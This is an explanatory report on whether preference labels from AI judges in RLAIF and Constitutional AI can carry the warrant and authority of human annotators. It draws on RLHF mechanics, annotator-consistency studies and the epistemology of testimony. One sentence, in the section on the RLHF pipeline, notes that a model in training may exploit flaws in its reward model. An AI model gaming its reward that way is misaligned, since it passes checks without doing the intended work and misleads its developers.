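# Whether human warrant survives when AI feedback replaces human preference labels

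## How a model's labels came to stand in for human ones

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model language and many facts, but the model also tends to reproduce whatever the writing contained, including harmful and foolish passages. Developers therefore train it further with preference labels, each of which records that one of two answers to the same prompt is better.

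At first people gave these labels, so the method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2022 researchers at Anthropic had a large language model (LLM) give some of the labels instead. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the same training with a model's labels, and the model that gives them is the AI labeler, which many papers call an "LLM judge". Cost is a large part of the motive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) names the expense of human annotation as a main limitation of RLHF, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that labels from a model were more than ten times cheaper.

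The saving is worthwhile only if the cheaper AI labels can serve the same purpose as human ones. Relying on a human label means relying on someone having read both answers and judged between them. An AI labeler has learned from many human judgments, but usually from none about the two answers it is comparing. Its labels might inherit the warrant of human labels, have some warrant of their own, or have neither, depending partly on what happens at each step of training.

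### A person compares two answers

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a friend who borrowed 200 euros three months ago and has not mentioned it since. The user wants the money back without damaging the friendship. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is short and suggests sending a friendly message this week that names the sum and proposes a date. Answer B is longer and warmer. It sympathizes with the user, suggests dropping a hint about a tight month, and advises letting the matter go if the friend does not react. A paid annotator reads both and picks A.

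For some pairs, a public fact largely determines which answer is better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. No public fact settles the loan pair, and a sensible person who knew everything about the two friends might still pick B.

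In RLHF as Liu and colleagues describe it, the comparison comes after a round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Comparisons then take over because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The developer collects many such choices and fits a reward model to them, that is, a model that assigns a score r(x, y) to any answer y to a prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

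P(A ≻ B | x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the annotator's choice of A widens the gap slightly, and a choice of B would have narrowed it. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to both scores would not change it. The label therefore carries no information about whether A is good advice, and both answers could be poor.

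The reward model is usually itself a pretrained language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It can therefore score answers that no annotator has seen, which the last stage requires. In that stage, the model in training writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The developer maximizes the expected score minus a penalty, τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which grows as the trained model π drifts from the fine-tuned model π_ref it started from; τ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the model may find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), omit the reward model and train on the pairs directly.

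Even in RLHF, then, nobody has judged most of the answers whose scores shape the final model. The annotator's view of the loan pair influences that model through a statistical generalization from her choice and thousands of others. RLHF does guarantee that each label at the start of the process records a person's choice about that specific pair.

### A model compares them instead

RLAIF removes that guarantee and changes little else. Lee and colleagues prompt the AI labeler with instructions, a few optional worked examples, the text and two candidate answers, and finally a cue such as "Preferred Response=". The labeler need not write a verdict, because the researchers take the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text and rescale them to add up to one.

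Language models often favor an answer because of its position, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. For the loan pair, the labeler might put 0.7 on answer A when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second, which averages to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. They also tried asking the labeler to write out its reasons before it chose. The averaged scores form a soft label, a split between the two answers where a single annotator would have given a plain choice. The reward model learns to reproduce the split, and the rest of the training runs as before. On summarizing and helpful dialogue, human evaluators liked the resulting models about as much as models trained with RLHF.

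Lee and colleagues also tested "direct" RLAIF, a shortcut that skips comparing pairs of answers. Instead, the labeler rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeler gives each one, and then rescaled. This method uses no preference labels, so any standing the training signal has must come from the labeler and its instructions.

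In 2022 Anthropic added a written list of principles and called the method Constitutional AI. Liu and colleagues summarize its two stages. In the first, a model answers prompts, then criticizes and rewrites its answers using the principles, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten versions. In the second, the model produces two answers to each prompt and an AI labeler picks the one that fits the principles better. The labeler would probably favor A over B under a principle such as "prefer the answer that is candid with the user", but might well favor B under "prefer the answer that shows more care for the user's feelings". Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, so AI only partly replaced people in this first case.

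Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a human prefers response A to response B with the probability that an AI does. The two probabilities can differ, and training does not reveal when they do, because the reward model fits whichever labels it receives.

### Where human judgment enters the AI labeler

Without a human annotator, human judgment can still reach the loan label by other routes, the broadest of which is the training text. An AI labeler has learned from advice columns, letters, novels and forum threads in which people lend money and regret it, and whatever it has learned about tact comes largely from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as evidence, since a model deciding that a principle applies to an answer draws on pretraining data for the meaning of the words and for intuitions about their use. However,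 nobody wrote that text to judge chatbot answers, and much of it is bad advice.

Many labelers have also had preference training of their own. Developers often build specialized judges by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) notes that the stronger models, such as GPT and Claude, themselves rely heavily on human annotation. A label from a distilled judge is therefore at least two steps removed from any annotator. But a labeler doesn't need preference training. The one in Lee and colleagues' experiments, a version of Google's PaLM 2, had learned to follow instructions but had never gone through reinforcement learning.

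When there are written principles, someone has chosen them. Coyne observes that the principles in Constitutional AI are specific enough to encode some of the designers' own preferences, whereas a request to "avoid harmfulness" encodes hardly any. The designers don't have to choose the principles themselves. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chooses them, and that group may be selected, for instance, because it is representative. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a model extracts them from existing human labels.

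The prompt also contains instructions and worked examples. Lee and colleagues' longer version of the instructions resembles the rating guide that a human annotator would get, and they picked their worked examples by hand. In other work, a model writes this material too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used strong models to write grading criteria for each prompt, with reference answers as a substitute for expert supervision. Criteria written with the reference answers identified the preferred response more accurately than those written without them, which suggests that the expert content helped even indirectly.

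All of these routes carry human judgments about other pairs, general rules, or what makes an answer good in general. Normally no person has judged the pair that the AI labels, since a human label would make the AI label unnecessary. Lee and colleagues' study is an exception because they wanted to compare the two kinds of label, so they had the model relabel pairs from datasets that people had already labeled.

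### What developers use now

The replacement is most complete in published research. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used Qwen 3, a large open model, to judge the answers in its preference data, then used the data to fit Bradley-Terry reward models and to train other models with DPO. It also tested a dedicated reward model as the source of the scores. The reward model did better than Qwen 3 on a standard test of such judges, but models trained on its scores did markedly worse than those trained on Qwen 3's.

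Large companies have used both human and model judgments. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google still fitted the reward function for its open model Gemma to pairs of answers that people had compared. It used a strong model as an automatic rater to tune the training and to catch answers that scored well without being good. By 2025, a model's grades had become part of the reward itself. Google trained Gemini 2.5 with both a reward model fitted to human comparisons and a "critic", a prompted model that graded answers against written rubrics.

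Human comparisons remain in use. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. It also states that Google used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data. The summary follows a European Commission template. According to ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, AI feedback belongs under "synthetic data" in that template, and datasets that a company pays people to label belong under "other sources". Google's synthetic data entry may therefore include AI labels, but it does not separate them from text that models wrote for other purposes.

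Two of Anthropic's system cards also omit, in their accounts of training, the share of preference labels that came from a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, states that paid workers help improve the company's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from June, has the same passage. Both describe later training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes its own role in training as crucial. That text has grown since 2022, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that it changed from a simple list of principles to a longer document meant to teach the model how to think.

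Both companies appear to still pay for human comparisons while also training on model output. The proportion of each is not known outside the companies. It is also uncertain how much a finished model's behavior depends on preference labels of either kind. In an informal study, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. If this is also true of other models, human writing and demonstrations may affect some traits more than comparisons of either kind do.

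### Warrant, testimony and authority

Suppose the AI labeler picks A, as the human annotator did. To ask whether its label is as good as hers, we need the concept of warrant from the theory of knowledge. Warrant is whatever makes it reasonable to accept a label as correct, even if the person accepting the label can't say what that is. For example, a developer may have warrant for relying on a careful annotator without being able to explain what makes her careful.

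Human warrant is the part of a label's warrant that comes from human judgments and would be lost if those judgments were baseless. If every annotator behind the AI labeler had clicked at random, and the people whose writing it learned from had no insight into friendship or money, very little would support its choice of A. Most of the warrant for that label, if it has any, is therefore human. By contrast, a label on two answers to a multiplication problem would keep its warrant however carelessly the annotators had worked, because a short program can check the product.

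A defeater is a reason that cancels the warrant one would otherwise have. It need not show that the label is wrong. If it turns out that the annotator picked the first answer in every pair, her choice of A is no longer a reason to believe A is the better advice, even if it is. The same is true of an AI labeler that favors whichever answer comes first. Lee and colleagues try to remove this defeater by running each pair in both orders.

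Testimony is a statement that others accept on the speaker's word. A developer relies on testimony when he takes an annotator's word that A is better. Authority is the standing to settle a matter because of who one is, whether or not one is right. Coyne distinguishes annotators who have authority from those who only extend the designers' judgment or supply evidence. He doubts that a lone annotator has authority, but thinks a random and representative group might if the developer agrees to it. Anthropic uses the word more loosely when it calls its constitution the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, meaning that other training and instructions must be consistent with the document. This ranks the constitution above the company's other guidance but gives it no standing with anyone else.

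The loan label raises three separate questions: whether it is likely to be right (its warrant from any source), whether it is right because of human judgments (its human warrant), and whether it binds anyone as a human decision might (its authority). A labeler that reasoned its way to good advice better than any annotator would have strong warrant but perhaps little human warrant. A representative panel of citizens could have a claim to settle what a public chatbot advises about debts between friends, even if its members were no wiser than anyone else. If the panel adopted a principle of candor and left an AI labeler to apply it, the principle might carry the panel's authority, but the choice of A over B would still be the labeler's interpretation of the principle in a case the panel never saw.

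## What a human preference label has to pass on

An AI labeler can take over only what the human annotator contributed, and developers rarely say what that was. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. An annotator may extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to decide, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. The same preference label could do any of these, and each would give the developer a different reason to train on it.

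### Three jobs behind one click

Suppose the chatbot's designers like direct advice and hire the annotator to apply that taste to the two answers about the 200 euros. This is a case of extension, in which her task is to pick the answer they would pick. If she picks A and they later look at the pair and prefer B, she got it wrong, and they have no reason to defer to her.

Suppose instead that the designers want to know which answer is more likely to recover the money and keep the friendship. The annotator's choice is then evidence, and it would be irrational for them to ignore it. Coyne adds that the fact in question may be about other people's views, such as whether most users would find a direct reminder rude. An annotator can help with that if she judges her community well or is part of a representative sample of it.

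Under the authority model, an annotator's choice gives the designers a reason to act that doesn't depend on first giving them a reason to believe something. Coyne compares a suitably chosen group of annotators to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the developer should follow, within limits, even when it disagrees. One objection is that annotators answer to the designers, who choose the questions and decide how the answers are counted. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then avoid interfering with them, and a developer could do the same.

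The table applies his account to the loan pair, supposing that 100 annotators split 60 to 40 in favor of A.

| What the annotators do | Who should label | How to check the labels | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who tend to choose as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own labels | A; the 40 votes for B are noise |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See how far annotators agree with one another | Usually A |
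| Give evidence about the public's preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Avoid both of those checks | The 60–40 split |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Avoid both of those checks | Whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Recording only the majority answer makes sense for questions of fact because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If five people each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right about 68% of the time. With 101 such people, the figure is about 98%. The theorem doesn't apply when the goal is to learn how people are split.

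Some of these jobs conflict with each other. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension inconsistent, because a developer who recruits a representative panel and then drops the members who prefer B has removed the independence that gave the panel its authority. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because they follow different standards, unless the designer's own preference is to get the facts right. In that case, the annotator should look for the facts. Evidence and authority combine best. In an example Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

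Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate questions and giving each its own process. For the loan pair, judging whether A's plan is likely to work calls for evidence. Extension is enough for deciding whether the chatbot should sound brisk or warm, since that choice is largely up to the company. Deciding how hard a chatbot used by millions should push people to confront their friends might call for authority, because reasonable people disagree and no independent standard settles the question.

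### Two early cases

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly based on how often they agreed with the researchers. Coyne notes that agreement below 75% counted against a candidate. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They stated that they were "aligning to our preferences", but listed this second, after the contractors' own preferences and before those of the customers who supplied the prompts. Extension therefore describes how OpenAI chose and guided its contractors better than it describes everything their labels contained. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeler,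 so any disagreement about those pairs went unrecorded.

Coyne also finds features that fit extension badly. Candidates had to assess their own ability to recognize speech that was sensitive for different groups, which matters mainly if they know something the designers do not. The general instructions called for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs but did not specify by whose standards. An annotator could apply company policy, her own view or her community's. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

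Anthropic's early work is his example of evidence. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. They selected workers by spot-checking their writing, guessing that good writers would also judge well. A later comparison of labels found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. That would be a poor result for a project of extension, but it is harder to interpret for one of evidence, because the researchers' labels are not the standard.

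Other details do count against these labels as evidence. Roughly 20 prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data when the team reviewed its pool, and pooling judgments helps less with so few people. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Coyne adds that the team discussed hard cases with workers in a Slack channel and so mixed its own judgment into theirs. This point is weaker, since in the paper's main account of data collection the channel was for ensuring fair pay and hearing about problems.

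### Whom the annotators represent

Neither team claimed that its annotators had authority, and neither pool of annotators could have supported that claim. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues expressly declined to call the contractors, the researchers or the customers the right source of preferences. For an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues surveyed 21 of their labelers and found a range of backgrounds but a skew toward White and American people. They argued that where people might disagree about what a model should do, the labelers should include people from the groups it affects.

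Whether an unrepresentative pool of annotators is a defect depends on what its labels are for. For extension, Coyne thinks the complaint is misplaced, because the designers need annotators who resemble them. Evidence about a community's views requires a sample in proportion to the community, while evidence about harm requires a variety of annotators, because sometimes only people in a particular position can foresee how an answer would hurt them. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) makes a similar case from the philosophy of science, arguing that blind spots often become visible only by contrast with another point of view. Its example is primatology, where accounts of social hierarchy neglected the active role of female animals until more women entered the field.

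Whatever authority the annotators have comes mostly from being representative, since nobody elected them and the chatbot's users never agreed to be bound by their judgments.

### Which jobs a model can take over

Extension transfers most easily because an extending label is correct if the designers would endorse it, whether a contractor or a model produced it. If the designers inspect a good sample of the AI labeler's choices, including pairs like the loan pair, and stand by them, the labels do what the contractors' labels did. The designers also keep full responsibility for the result. But their endorsement has to rest on inspection, because approving a principle of candor does not mean approving each choice a model makes under it.

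An AI labeler can supply evidence if it is reliable, but whether that evidence is still human depends on where the reliability comes from. A human annotator can be evidence of public opinion by being a member of the public, like a poll respondent, while a model can at best be a good detector of that opinion. If 40% of people prefer B, a sample of people will show this even if nobody in the sample knows it, but a model has to have learned it.

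Authority looks impossible to transfer to an AI labeler, because Coyne ties it to random or representative selection. The labeler is not a member of the population, and no lottery or vote selected it. A developer might agree to follow the model's choices, but the public would still have no part in them.

An AI labeler with no authority of its own might still pass on someone else's, but only as far as the rules it applies decide the case. A clerk who refuses a building permit represents nobody, yet the refusal binds because an elected council adopted the zoning rule the clerk applied. Similarly, a representative body could adopt principles for an AI labeler to apply, and the labels would carry the body's authority. Coyne takes roughly this view of Collective Constitutional AI, in which he thinks the model extends the judgments of the representative body rather than those of the designers.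 The analogy is also weakened by a difference in accountability, because citizens can make a clerk explain a decision, while it is disputed whether a machine can answer for a claim.

### Applying rules that the public chose

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried this with Anthropic. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants learned that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform for submitting and voting on short statements.

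The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that training could not carry out, which left 275 statements. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

A statement accepted by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72. A statement accepted by 99% and 40% scores about 0.40, although a large majority of people overall may accept it if the first group is bigger. The measure is meant to stop a majority from overriding a minority. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because a minority too small or scattered to form its own group can be outvoted within each group.

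The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement scoring 0.72 would have just missed it. Huang and colleagues chose it because it gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to "choose the response that" has some quality. Then they trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics.

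The experiment is an incomplete case of delegation. The researchers, rather than the public, decided how to select, merge and phrase the principles, though they recorded these choices carefully. Both models also used the same human feedback data for helpfulness. This followed the original method: *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human labels for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness. The loan pair mainly concerns helpfulness, so the preference would probably have depended on crowdworkers' labels.

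Suppose the public's principles did govern the loan label. One principle prefers the response that "gives clear and concise answers", so it favors A. Another prefers the friendliest response, so it probably favors B. Participants voted on each principle separately, not on which should prevail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this left the trade-offs "up to the model" and that real use would need much more human input. Anthropic has explained that in Constitutional AI the model draws one principle at random for each comparison, so the loan label could depend on which principle was drawn.

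### How much the principles leave open

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often written principles settle a comparison. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which of two answers was favored by each of the 21 statements that Huang and colleagues had used to start the Polis discussion. They classed a pair as "consensus" if at least one principle favored one answer and none favored the other, "conflict" if principles favored different answers, and "indifference" if no principle favored either. Across two public datasets of safety comparisons, principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs.

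When the principles agree on which response is better, the labeler applies them as a clerk would, and the label can carry the authority of whoever adopted them. When the principles favor neither response, the label lacks that authority because the body that adopted them made no decision that bears on the pair. When the principles conflict, the labeler has to rank them. Legislatures leave such choices to officials and judges too, but constrain them through published reasons, precedent and appeal. Buyl and colleagues argue that delegation to models needs similar controls to be legitimate, and that current practice lacks them.

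Models also rank principles differently from people. Buyl and colleagues inferred each labeler's ranking from its choices when principles conflicted, then counted the pairs of principles it ordered differently from the human annotators. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed on about 35% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on about 53%. Reward models trained on the human labels differed on 14–20%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may give different results. Still, a public that adopted both candor and kindness as principles could not assume that an AI labeler would balance them as people do.

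On the same data, human annotators' labels contradicted a consensus of the principles 28.9% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Buyl and colleagues call such departures arbitrary, which is a little harsh because the annotators had never seen these principles and GPT-4o decided what each one required. But the comparison favors delegation in one respect. If the public expresses its decision as principles, a model may follow them more faithfully than a crowd using its own intuitions.

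Delegation can therefore preserve some authority, provided the body is representative, the developer accepts its decisions, and the principles determine which response in a pair is better. The body's authority would extend further if it also voted on priorities or sample cases. Caputo points out that the public can read the principles and argue about them, which is another advantage over crowdworkers' labels.

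A company could exploit this partial success. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", adapting a term that Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use for companies that obscure their own agency behind a technology. A developer launders responsibility when it presents its labels as the verdict of experts or the public but keeps much of the control. If the chatbot then does harm, the blame seems to fall partly on the annotators. With an AI labeler, the company can also shift blame to the model, by crediting the public with the principle and the model with its application, although the company selected both the wording and the model. Coyne presents responsibility laundering as a risk and accuses no particular company. Huang and colleagues are not doing this, since they list their own choices and do not claim that their participants speak for the American public, but a company that advertised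 their result without those qualifications would be.

### Labels with no settled preference behind them

So far this report has treated human labels as a source of warrant that AI labels might inherit. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether those labels reflect genuine preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently months later. Researchers call these answers "non-attitudes". In other cases people do have relevant concerns but construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. An annotator might choose A for the loan pair after a week of trying to collect money owed to her, and B after a quarrel with a friend.

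Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in the PRISM dataset, which has annotators from 75 countries. They found 44 cases in which one person gave exactly the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases illustrate it but don't measure how common it is. The classification also relied on the researchers' own judgment.

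In the dataset of *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, about 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

To compare annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

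inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

A value near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and calling a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority classification for 18.6% of requests.

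That is a large effect for a choice few developers make deliberately, but it needs careful interpretation. The ratio compares different requests within a theme, so someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can look as inconsistent as someone who answers at random. Using either half of the panel alone also changed the majority label on some requests. By the paper's count, the consistent half flipped 17 and the inconsistent half flipped 11. The result shows that the majority label depends heavily on who is in the pool, but not that the filtered labels are correct. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

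PluriHarms also differs from the loan pair. Its annotators were all based in the United States, and they rated requests on a scale, whereas RLHF annotators compare answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier and that people probably have stable preferences when one is clearly better. A small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) supports them. Ten people repeated their comparisons after three days, and the choices they had marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better".

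*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that people may not recognize their own choices even minutes later. Fifty participants compared chatbot answers and then justified each choice, but in 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of those cases, and many praised the answer they had rejected. Ordinary annotation involves no such trick, so the experiment does not show that 91% of labels are wrong. It suggests that, for many choices, annotators retain little that they could later confirm or defend.

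### What a model learns from such labels

If the inconsistency is random, a model can partly see through it. Suppose that 90% of annotators with a settled view prefer A, but that a share f of all labels are coin flips. The model then sees A win with probability

0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.5 × f

When f is 0.3, this is 0.78. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.3, but A still scores higher. The human warrant for preferring A survives in the labels as a whole, even though 30% of them individually had none.

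Inconsistency that is biased in one direction does not cancel out like this. If the less consistent annotators are also more permissive, as they were in PluriHarms, more labels of the same kind will repeat the bias. Close pairs, such as the loan pair, are the most vulnerable. Wu found that swapping 30% of the labels in a training set did far more damage when the swaps were on the closest pairs than on the clearest ones.

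Standard checks can miss the problem. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With half of them swapped, the labels held no information about which answer people preferred, but the reward model still tended to score longer answers higher. A person with no view of the loan pair may reveal that by choosing differently next week. A model trained on her labels could give B the same high score every time because B is longer, so its consistency would not be evidence that anyone preferred B.

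An unsettled label does different damage to each of the jobs Coyne describes. Designers who wanted labels to extend their own judgment lose little, because they can decide the pair themselves. As evidence of what the public prefers, the label is worthless if people had no preference and misleading if the wording of the question produced one. The label loses its authority less easily. A legislature can decide which side of the road people drive on even if hardly anyone cares which, and a panel's choice of A might bind a developer even if its members could as easily have chosen B. But if the panel chooses A under one phrasing of the question and B under another, the developer has two conflicting decisions, and neither shows which one to follow.

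## The transmission view: a label can pass on only what its sources had

Suppose the annotators whose choices trained an AI labeler were careful and had settled views, so their labels had as much warrant as human labels can have. The labeler then picks A for the loan pair, which none of the annotators saw. The transmission view is the strictest account of whether their warrant can reach this label. On this view, a hearer can gain from testimony only what the speaker already had.

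The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divides the view into two principles about any claim p, such as "A is the better answer".

- Necessity: a hearer knows p on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows p.
- Sufficiency: if the speaker knows p, and the hearer believes p on the basis of the speaker's testimony and has no undefeated defeater, then the hearer knows p too.

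Under the necessity condition, a developer who takes an annotator's word that answer A is better doesn't know that it is if she chose it by tossing a coin, even if A is in fact better. Under the sufficiency condition, if she knows that A is better, then he knows it too, although he has read neither answer, as long as he has no undefeated defeater. A defeater is undefeated if no further reason cancels it. If he hears that she always picks the first answer, he loses his knowledge, unless he then learns that the complaint was about someone else.

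*Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman 2019) collects cases against both the necessity and the sufficiency principle, and those against sufficiency apply easily to annotation. In one, from Christopher Peacocke, Mary sometimes finds out about the weather by looking outside and sometimes by consulting astrology. When she has looked, she knows that it is raining. A friend who takes her word for it doesn't know, because she would have told him the same thing if she had consulted astrology. A developer is in the friend's position when an annotator reads carefully in the morning and clicks at random in the afternoon. In a case from Jennifer Lackey, a visitor to Chicago happens to ask directions from the only reliable person in a district of liars and incompetents, and gets a true answer by luck. A developer who happens to draw a careful annotator's label from a careless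 pool is equally lucky. A knowledgeable annotator is therefore not enough for a human label to pass on knowledge, but the case against AI labels rests on the necessity principle.

### Why the speaker must have it first

The usual argument for necessity is an analogy with memory. Nobody can know something today by remembering it unless they knew it earlier, and testimony seems to do between people what memory does within one person. Tyler Burge developed this analogy in his 1993 paper "Content Preservation". Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes his description of both processes as "purely preservative", meaning that they keep a judgment available with whatever support it had, without adding to its content or support. For example, a mathematician who proves a lemma on Monday and uses it on Friday relies on memory, but the memory isn't part of the proof.

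Burge combined this with what Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, calls the Acceptance Principle, the principle that people have a general right to accept what others present as true, without first showing that others are reliable, as long as nothing counts against it. According to Graham, Burge held in 1993 that someone who accepts a theorem from a person who has proved it can know it a priori, that is, without support from the senses, but by 2011 he thought that warrant from testimony is always empirical. This weakens the analogy between memory and testimony, because remembering a proof leaves its warrant a priori and hearing about one apparently does not, so the hearer seems to contribute something to the warrant.

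Michael Dummett held that nobody can come to know something through a chain of testimony unless the first person in the chain knew it. Robert Audi wrote that a speaker's testimony cannot give a hearer knowledge that the speaker lacks. But Audi applies this only to knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he thinks testimony can generate justification. A developer seldom needs to know that response A is better, but does need it to be reasonable to accept the label. An argument against AI labels therefore requires the principle that a label can pass on warrant only if its source had it, which is more than Audi grants.

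Michael Welbourne thought that a listener can receive a speaker's knowledge just by believing her, but only when she means to pass knowledge on. *What is Transmission?* (Greco, 2015) discusses his example of someone who enters a competition to guess the weight of a cake and says "5 lb 4 oz". Even if the guess is right, anyone who believes him has misunderstood what he was doing. Annotators can also end up guessing when a form requires them to choose and they have no opinion, and on the transmission view such a choice passes on nothing.

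Some philosophers go further and hold the inheritance view, on which the hearer's belief rests on the same evidence that justifies the speaker's. In David Owens's example, a person accepts a theorem from someone who has just proved it, and his belief rests on her proof even if he couldn't follow any of it. Similarly, the developer's confidence in A would rest on the annotator's reading of the two answers.

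Pooled labels are hard to reconcile with this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two detectives who each report that a theft had exactly one culprit. One has strong evidence that Steph acted alone, and the other has strong evidence that Seth did. A listener who hears only "there was one thief" is surely justified in believing it, but if he inherited both bodies of evidence, they would undermine each other. Two annotators might likewise prefer A for incompatible reasons, one because she assumes the friend has forgotten the loan and the other because he assumes the friend hopes the user has forgotten it. The developer records only their votes for A. A method that pools thousands of choices probably doesn't pass on the annotators' grounds in Owens's sense, though it could still depend on the annotators having had grounds.

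### The argument against AI labels

With necessity extended to warrant, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human warrant reaches a label only if some person earlier in the chain had warrant for the same judgment that the label records.
2. No person earlier in the chain judged this pair of answers.
3. Nobody has warrant for a judgment about a pair without having judged it.
4. Therefore, no human warrant reaches the label.

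The conclusion concerns human warrant alone. It leaves open whether the label has warrant from another source.

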